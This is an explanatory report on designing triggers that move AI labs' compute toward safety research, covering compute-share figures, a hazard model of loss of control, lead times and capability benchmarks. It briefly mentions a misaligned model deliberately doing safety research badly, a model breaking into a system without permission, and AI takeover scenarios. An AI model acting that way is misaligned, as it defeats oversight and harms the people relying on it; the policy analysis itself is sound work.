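# Choosing the Signal That Triggers a Shift of AI Research Labor Toward Safety

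## What would a trigger change, and what makes one good?

Automated research labor is the research work that AI systems do, such as writing code, running experiments, reading the results and proposing what to try next. AI companies use much of this labor for research on AI itself. They choose how to divide it between capability research, which trains stronger models and finds better methods, and safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. A trigger is a rule, made in advance, that raises safety research's share of the resources when a specified quantity reaches a set level or a specified event occurs. How good a trigger is depends largely on which quantity or event it uses.

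### AI systems as researchers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The end point of that trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to R&D World, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

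Compute, the processing power of AI chips, is the obvious unit for this labor, because a developer's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run, and the experiments those copies design need chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both doubles it. If safety research behaves like software progress in general, which it may not, a safety team with twice the AI agents but no extra chips for experiments would get well short of twice the results.

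Compute is also something outsiders can measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process." For these reasons, most proposals use a safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to safety research. This share measures only effort, since a developer can devote a lot of compute to safety research and learn nothing from it.

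### Where the compute goes now

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, lists three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models (inference) to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for its stock offering, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool," so a chip used for safety research is not earning money or training the next model.

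Real accounts don't fit neatly into three categories. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add separate categories for idle chips and for the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. They would also count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it helps safety too. A developer that defined capability research more narrowly would report a higher safety share for the same work.

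The most direct figure for safety comes from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and AI-driven research used about 12 percent. These shares may overlap, since AI agents can work on safety. Other figures are rough shares that Gan and the research group Epoch AI derived from financial accounts and press reports.

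| Developer and period | Use of compute | Share | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 13–20, 2026 | Safety research | about 6% | research compute | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, July 13–20, 2026 | AI-driven research | about 12% | research compute | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Paying customers | at most 27% | compute spending | Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Paying customers | at most 38% | compute spending | Gan |
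| Anthropic, 2025 | Training ($4.1 billion, against $2.7 billion for inference) | about 60% | the two combined | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and training | about half | all compute | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development | about three quarters | compute spending | Gan |

Only the 6 percent figure isolates safety research, and it covers one week at one company. The 27 percent bound is also looser than it looks, because the remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and internal use along with research. Gan's model assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, which is plausible given the table but not measured.

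The base column matters because the same chips make up a larger percentage of research compute than of all compute. In Gan's split, safety research gets 5 percent of all compute and research of both kinds gets 55 percent, so safety gets 5/55, or about 9 percent, of research compute. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute would be 3 percent of all its compute if research took half of the total, and about 4.4 percent if research took 73 percent.

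Some proposals set safety's share of research and others its share of all compute, so they are easy to misread. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a floor of 25 percent of all compute for safety research in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. That is stricter than a third of research, because the proposal also reserves at least 70 percent of compute for serving outside customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. If customers got exactly 70 percent, safety research would get at least 25 of the remaining 30 points, or 83 percent.

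The choice of base also affects how a developer can hit a target. Suppose a rule requires a higher share of research compute for safety, and a developer with Gan's split moves half its capability research compute to serving customers. Safety's share of research compute rises from 9 to about 17 percent, even though safety research gets no more compute than before. That might still be a good outcome, since capability research has slowed, but it is not what the rule appeared to guarantee. If the base is all compute, the share rises only when safety research gets a larger part of the total.

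The pool is growing fast. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July through September 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). One percentage point of that quarterly bill is roughly $100 million. If the safety share stays constant, the safety and capability budgets will therefore both grow rapidly, at the same rate.

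### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has a signal, a level, an action and a decider. For example, a company might commit to raising safety research to 20 percent of all its compute within 30 days if outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. The added compute would come from capability research, and a board committee would rule on whether the condition had been met. In this invented example, the signal is the measured speedup, the level is a factor of two, the action is the move to 20 percent, and the decider is the committee.

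Leaving any of these vague lets the developer avoid the commitment. The action most needs spelling out, including how large a share moves, of what base, by when, and at whose expense. In Gan's model, it matters a good deal where the compute comes from. Taking it from customers reduces their service but leaves the arrival date of every new capability unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays all later capabilities, by about 0.11 months at the end of the period for each percentage point moved. A rule that specifies only "more compute for safety" therefore leaves open whether the company's capability development slows down.

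A trigger is a form of what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls conditional pacing, which applies only while some condition holds. The alternative is an unconditional rule, such as a fixed cap on research compute for the whole period of rapid progress. A trigger needs a condition worth relying on, and there are five main candidates:

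- Dangerous-capability milestones. A model passes a test that indicates it could do something specific and harmful, or could take over work that only human researchers used to do.
- Measured AI research speedup, meaning how much faster AI progress runs because AI systems do part of the research. This differs from researchers' own productivity gain: an engineer who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for chips to run the experiment.
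- Calendar dates. The share rises on a day fixed in advance, whatever the models can do by then.
- Estimated risk levels. Assessors put a number on the chance of catastrophe, and the share rises when the number gets too high. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month.
- Warning incidents. Something goes wrong in the real world or in a test, such as a model breaking into a system it had no permission to enter.

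### Four tests for a signal

A good trigger should be measurable. Two competent parties with the same access should get about the same reading, and get it often enough to act on. A date easily meets this standard, but catastrophic risk is harder to measure this way because the estimate depends heavily on who makes it.

A good trigger should be hard to game, meaning that a developer can't easily change the reading without changing the danger. A developer might train a model to do badly on a particular test, or delay the test until after a launch. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest tracking capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They want some of the benchmarks kept private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

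A trigger can miss, meaning that it fails to fire when it should. For example, a trigger could be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore learn a dangerous skill in the second stage without any change in its pretraining loss, and the trigger would miss it. A trigger can also raise a false alarm, meaning that it fires when it need not, which takes compute away from customers or capability research for little benefit. Lowering the level at which a trigger fires usually leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

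One test of a trigger is its lead time, which is the time between the trigger firing and the arrival of the danger it is meant to precede. Research takes time to produce anything usable, so a signal could pass the other three tests and still be worthless if it came only a month before the danger.

### Why wait for a signal at all?

If safety research is worth more compute, a developer could simply give it more today. There are three decent reasons not to.

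The most obvious is cost. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, so if it takes chips from customers, it has to ration them or turn some away. In Gan's model, if the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent of all compute at customers' expense, customers lose 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months the model covers, or about two months' worth. The compute can come from capability research instead, which Gan finds is probably cheaper based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, but that slows the company down.

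Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to competitors if it failed to automate its own research. That risk is real, but its size depends on the lab's lead. In Gan's scenario, a lab that halves its capability research finishes in about 22 months rather than 18, because computing power keeps growing. A lab a year ahead of its nearest rival could accept that delay and stay ahead, but a lab level with a competitor could not, and a trigger that binds only one of the two may just change which finishes first.

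One reason to wait is that AI systems are getting better at research. A chip-hour that produces mediocre safety research this year may produce excellent safety research next year, so it could make sense to save the compute until then. Whether this works depends on which kind of research automation speeds up first, and there are reasons to expect it to be capability research. Much capability work has a clear measure of success, such as whether a model trains faster. It also relies on engineering, which current systems do well, and it makes money. Progress in safety is often harder to recognize. Alignment theory is the extreme case, since it depends on new ideas and even experts struggle to tell good ones from bad. Safety research also has a problem that capability research doesn't, because a misaligned model would have a motive to do it badly.

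This argument has exceptions. Some capability work, especially on better methods for the first stage of training, needs huge experiments, so extra AI labor helps it less. Some safety work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, is mostly engineering and should automate well. The argument and its exceptions both rest on judgments about kinds of work, which measurements could overturn. But if those judgments are roughly right, a developer that waits for excellent AI safety researchers will have excellent AI capability researchers first, and the danger would grow fastest while the developer was saving its compute.

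Gan's model also supports acting early. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger, so gaining it earlier protects more. Holding safety research at 14.8 percent throughout cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting at 25.8 percent and dropping to 5 percent once the models are three tenths of the way up the capability scale cuts it to 52 percent, at the same cost to customers. Gan takes the 75 percent as an assumption from an AI Futures Project example, so the comparison between the two schedules is more informative than either number. The advantage of early safety research also weakens if such research becomes productive fast enough, as advocates of waiting expect. And "early" in the model means just after AI has fully automated software engineering, so the results don't show what a developer should do before then.

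Uncertainty about how well safety research works is a weak reason to delay increasing it. Gan compared constant safety shares fixed in advance with the shares a fully informed regulator would pick. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, committing early raised catastrophe risk by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. The increase reached 5.9 points only in versions where safety research also made models more capable. A modest shift toward safety now therefore looks easy to defend, and a trigger makes most sense for the larger, more expensive shift that developers are unwilling to make yet.

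### Pacing, and the rules developers have published

The idea of a trigger is part of a wider argument in 2026 about pacing, which means deliberately delaying the development of AI systems of a given capability. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The AI Futures Project called for more direct limits on compute. In November, Larsen and Dean proposed capping capability research at 15 percent. They roughly estimate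 that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive rise in AI capability by a year. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, outlined legislation that would include speed limits, and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

It is unclear whether any developer has published a trigger tied to its safety share, but several published commitments resemble one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds, including one for AI-accelerated research, to safety measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each lab cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a set milestone. These rules have signals and levels, but they require a safeguard or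 a result, so a company could meet them whether it devoted 6 percent of its research compute to safety or 2 percent. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to alignment set a share but no signal.

Anthropic has come close to proposing a trigger but has not adopted one. Its September analysis discussed reserving compute for safety work as one possible use of its measurements, according to EconoTimes, and the company wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing. Anthropic thus named a condition, but not a threshold or the size of the change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues go further and specify a signal, an action and who decides. They want the government to measure frontier capabilities and adjust the minimum safety share accordingly, with the developer having no say in when the share changes.

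## How early must a trigger fire?

A trigger has to fire early enough to leave time for four steps. Someone has to notice that the signal has reached the trigger level, and someone has to decide to act on it. Chips and people then have to move to safety research, and that research has to produce something that makes models less dangerous.

### Where the time goes

Detection can be slow even when the measurement is simple. Anthropic published its July figure for safety's share of research compute 59 days after the end of the week it covered. Anthropic could presumably see the number sooner, but a regulator who relied on publication would have waited about two months. Signals that require judgment may take longer. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder, their milestone for an AI that fully automates software engineering. But they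 warn that by the time people agree an AI has reached it, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

A trigger mainly saves time on the decision, because the company or government debates it in advance. Some delay remains, because someone still has to rule that the condition holds. Lifland and colleagues also point out that a government might change its mind before it acts, and that some federal measures may need approval from Congress.

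A company can reassign chips quickly if it treats them as one pool, as Anthropic says it does. The rules for using them take longer to get right. Lifland and colleagues would start with a low minimum for safety research, about 5 percent of all compute, and adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress. They would raise the minimum to their proposed 25 percent only after that. They recommend piloting this now, which would shorten the lead time because most of the adjustment would be done before the trigger fires.

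The research probably takes longest, and its duration is the hardest to estimate. The blog Noahpinion describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days, they improved performance by 97 percent, against 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. That is fast, but it is only one problem, and we can't tell from the result how much less likely a catastrophe became. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. So one developer expected even a limited round of improvements to take more than a month.

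### A model of the race between danger and knowledge

To compare the time research needs with the time left, one needs a model that connects compute, capability and danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides one. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Capability, written F, runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

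dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the fraction that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is one half in Gan's scenario, so a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The term φ(F) measures how productive the current model is at research. It grows with F, so each gain in capability speeds up the next one.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

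dS/dt = σ × y(s)

The safety share, s, is a fraction of all compute. The multiplier y equals 1 at the lab's usual share, and σ is how fast knowledge grows at that share. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it provides, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the danger at a given capability and pace. The danger itself is a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet:

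hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the hazard from operating a model of a given capability. This hazard adds up month by month, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second term is the hazard from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how quickly.

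Because of this split, a trigger that slows development reduces risk only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra months. Without new safety knowledge, a slower lab faces the same total hazard from advancing and more hazard from operating, because it operates each model for longer. In the extreme case where safety research produces nothing, Gan finds that holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

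### Seventeen months of safety research

Gan takes three numbers from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. In that example, 18 months at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a good safety regime cuts that to about 40 percent, and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan adds that compute doubles every six months and that the same compute produces ten times as much research at the end of the period as at the start.

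Gan solves for the speed of safety research that would produce the drop from 75 to 40 percent, treating the safety regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent safety share and no growth in compute. On these assumptions, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Operating the final model with no safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1; a constant hazard of 1.20 a month, for example, would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.) The scenario's goal is to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, so the hazard has to fall about 57-fold, or 5.8 halvings.

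Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 100 percent, a 20-fold increase, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. At that rate each halving takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months.

That is a lower bound, because a lab with all its compute in safety research can't develop the stronger model it is preparing for, and because the calculation leaves out the hazard from advancing. With the usual 5 percent of its compute in safety research, the lab would need 47 months for the same 5.8 halvings. It would get about 2.2 halvings in the 18 months of full-speed development.

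Full-speed development therefore leaves less than a month to spare even under impossible assumptions, so the lab must delay. If the rival allows 12 months of delay, the lab has 30 months in total. Gan shows that this is enough only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. Below that, no allocation of compute meets both the limit on danger and the limit on delay.

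### Learn first, then replay

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. In the learning phase, which lasts up to 12 months, the lab stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops its models along the path it would have followed at full speed, but reaches each milestone later by the length of the learning phase.

This works because compute keeps growing during the wait. After a year the lab has four times as much, so capability research that would have needed half of its compute now needs only an eighth. The other seven eighths can go to safety research while capability continues to rise. In the scenario, this version keeps hazard below the limit if research productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value, not far above the 0.57 that any policy needs. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent at 0.69 times the fitted productivity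 and to 2 percent at the fitted productivity.

It is also hard to imagine a company doing it, since customers get nothing for 30 months. If the fitted productivity is right, a milder version is enough. The lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21.0 percent of compute to capability research, 40.1 percent to safety and 38.9 percent to customers. Customers lose about half the value of the first two years' services, but 4.1 percent of the value over all five years. The remaining risk is 8 percent.

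Both versions start at the Automated Coder. The trigger for the learning phase therefore has to be based on an earlier event, because detecting the event and deciding how to respond take time, and capability research continues meanwhile. Waiting for a clear breach of the hazard limit would be much too late. At full speed the lab crosses that limit in month 13.1, when capability is only about 0.35.

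### Months left at each level

Few triggers would stop capability research. Suppose a trigger raises safety research's share of all compute from 5 to 20 percent, and the extra compute comes from what would have served customers, so AI capabilities still arrive on the same dates. How much this helps depends on when the trigger fires.

Gan's parameters are enough to work this out. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every 12 months, as Gan notes in the companion paper on safety funding. The solution to the capability equation gives the month at which capability reaches level F:

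t = 12 × log₂[1 + 1.828 × (1 − 10^(−F)) / 0.9]

At the halfway level, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, the quantity in the square brackets is 2.389, and t is 15.1 months, which agrees with Gan's date for the halfway point. The following table is calculated from Gan's parameters. Of its figures, only the halfway date and the three quarters of hazard still ahead at that point appear in the paper. "Final hazard" means the hazard just before the end of the period, compared with the same lab without a trigger.

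| Capability level when the trigger fires | Month at full speed | Months left | Share of total hazard still ahead | Cut in final hazard if the shift is immediate | Cut if the shift takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 100% | 54% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 97% | 40% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 91% | 26% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 75% | 12% | none |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 48% | 4% | none |

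A trigger at the halfway level leaves 2.9 months before the period ends. It looks prudent on capability alone, since half the climb and three quarters of the danger are still ahead, but if detection, decision and reallocation take three months in total, the research starts after the period has ended. The same trigger at level 0.1 would have cut the final hazard by about a third.

Level 0.5, which isn't a score on any existing test, is the point in Gan's scenario at which a model is about 3.2 times as productive at research as the Automated Coder, for the same compute. A developer that planned to act once its models were three times as productive at research would therefore act in about month 15 of 18.

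The dates in the table move later if the extra compute for safety research comes from capability research instead. Cutting capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute at the halfway level extends the remaining time from 2.9 months to 3.4. Halving capability research gives 4.0 months, and cutting it to 7.7 percent gives 6.7. The same cut gains more time if made earlier. Halving capability research at level 0.1 extends the remaining time from 12.0 months to 15.2.

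How much time a slowdown gains also depends on which part of research stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period, in which a company holds a new model back from its own AI research, gains more time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. That would make up for a trigger that fired slightly late, but it falls far short of 17 months of research.

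Pausing also does harm after a certain point. Gan compares the hazard of waiting with the later hazard that new knowledge removes. If the lab pauses and moves its capability compute into safety research, an extra month of delay reduces total hazard until month 16.7 and increases it afterward. By then the model in use is already dangerous, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. This result assumes that the danger ends when development reaches the top of the scale. If the danger continues, late delay looks better because the knowledge keeps protecting people.

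### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says these figures are implications of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. The required productivity stays at 0.57 even if a reader replaces the 75 percent chance of catastrophe with 25, 10 or 5 percent, as long as the hazard limit gets stricter in proportion. If the limit stays at 0.0492 a month, a lower chance of catastrophe makes it easier to meet. At 25 percent, hazard has to fall about 12-fold, which would take about 10.5 months of all-out safety research by the same arithmetic.

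The length of the takeoff period is very uncertain. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research but says it is less clear how much that automation will accelerate capabilities. If the takeoff period lasts 18 months, 2.9 months remain after the halfway level. Doubling the period to 36 months raises that only to 4.1 months, because the lab has much more compute by then. If the period lasts 9 months, 1.8 remain. Growing compute and self-improving research speed up progress near the end, so a late trigger leaves little time whether the period lasts 9 months or 36. That would change only if research hit an obstacle that more compute and better models couldn't overcome.

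The assumption that early knowledge keeps its value is less certain. Researchers who study the first Automated Coder might learn things that no longer apply to a much stronger system. If half of the knowledge fades over the takeoff period, learn-then-replay fails at the fitted value for safety research productivity and works only if productivity is slightly higher. If safety research productivity also triples as models improve, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Even then, the gain from waiting is small. A pause at month 9.2 cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. A lab that aims for month 9.2 but pauses a few months late also gets close to the dates at which pausing backfires.

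Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces hazard, which is the number that matters most. If the true productivity is half the fitted value, each halving of hazard takes 5.9 months with all compute on safety, and the full requirement takes about 34 months. The experiment that Noahpinion describes suggests that AI systems could raise productivity by doing good safety research, but a better score on one research problem doesn't translate into a lower hazard.

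Estimates of how much time is needed differ by years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped that "even an extra year or two" gained by pacing would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Gan's scenario can accommodate both views, with 17 months if safety research gets all AI research labor and nearly four years if it keeps its usual 5 percent.

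The time available may be shorter than either. In August, members of Lifland's team gave median dates for the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that by mid-November many people were revising their forecasts, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. If only that much time remains, a company that decided today to raise safety's share of research labor from 5 to 20 percent, and took three months to do it, would have three to nine months of extra safety research. At Gan's fitted productivity, that would cut the final hazard by 12 to 32 percent.

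## Can dangerous-capability milestones serve as the trigger?

AI developers already use capability milestones to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a company could use similar milestones to decide when to give safety research more compute. A milestone can be a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or automating software engineering. It can also be a level on a general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Companies have written milestones for specific abilities into their policies since 2023, while triggers based on an index are still mostly proposals.

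### Specific abilities

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies and nine of the policies set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research automated at the level of a human expert.

Most companies describe these thresholds in words. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had a similar threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices beyond what they could have done with 2021 tools.

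The cheapest way to test for such an ability is to ask the model questions. Anthropic scored its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems, and tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. It also ran uplift trials, which more closely resemble the real threat. In an uplift trial, researchers typically give some novices access to the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets. All these tests can underestimate a model if testers don't get its best work, for example because they give it poor tools or too little time. Seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to guard against this.

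Someone then has to decide whether the results amount to "significant" help. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, but most companies did not. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Flexibility may be sensible for choosing safeguards, but it makes a trigger easier to dispute. OpenAI once described its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If a company had promised to move a tenth of its compute to safety at that threshold, it would have had a strong reason to argue that its system had not reached it.

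Some of these abilities also have little to do with how much safety research a company needs. If a model can help novices make weapons, the urgent response is to filter customers' requests and protect the model from theft, and alignment research would do little to help. Automated AI research is a better trigger for moving research compute, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers makes every later danger arrive sooner.

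### Time horizons and METR's November update

The best-known measure of progress toward automated software engineering is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take on each one. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

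By early 2026 the best models were solving almost all of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would take on them.

That interval is too wide for a trigger. In METR's latest results, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that pace going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes 13 months. Suppose a company had promised to act at 24 hours. It could have been five months late already, if the true horizon was 66 hours, or had almost eight months left, if it was 5.3 hours.

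METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 20, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. It used a harder set of tests, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24-hour tasks, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. Capability triggers work well when progress beats the forecast, because they fire earlier.

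The models did much worse when tasks required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of research that software tests leave out, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. A milestone based on coding tasks could therefore trigger the shift while people still make most of the important research decisions.

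A trigger based on the judgment tasks, where models still have room to improve, would probably fire late, because a model that designs evaluations as well as METR's staff would already be a capable AI researcher. It would also be harder to check. Whether a program works can be tested automatically, but METR's researchers had to read and rate the evaluations themselves, and other experts might rate them differently.

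Better statistics help with only part of this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters more for a trigger, which depends on the level, than for forecasters, who mostly need the trend. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is more than four months of progress.

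Performance on test tasks also differs from performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from general capability scores with data on internal model use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This counts more against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements. The gap still matters for a trigger, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. A company has to specify whether its milestone refers to a benchmark or to work that its own researchers have handed over to AI.

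### The 205-point proposal

A general index avoids arguments about which ability matters most. The ECI combines benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can keep rising after models have solved the easier ones. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 19, 2026) proposes using the ECI to set the share of compute that companies devote to safety, which would continue to rise as models became more capable.

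The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. Applied to research compute, 25 percent is about four times the 6 percent that EconoTimes reported for Anthropic in July. Applied to all compute, it is roughly six to eight times Anthropic's share.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, with the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack. ptd puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3–6 billion for the hack. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI score of 169. A 5-point gain in ECI used to accompany a doubling of METR's time horizon, and ptd assumes for simplicity that it also doubles the danger.

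The rest is arithmetic. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. At 5 points each, that puts the threshold between 203 and 208. With the middle damage figure, $4.5 billion, it comes out at 205:

169 + 5 × log₂(700 / 4.5) ≈ 205

The step from time horizons to danger is the weakest. ptd calls it "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and the result depends heavily on it. The same calculation would give a threshold of 242 if danger doubled every 10 points, and 187 if it doubled every 2.5 points.

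An extra point on a capability measure may not always add the same amount of danger. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Time horizons have this problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

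The Binance figure is also a shaky starting point. It comes from a single event, and the damage from a hack depends on the victim's defenses and on luck as well as on the model. The attackers may not have used the strongest public model at the time.

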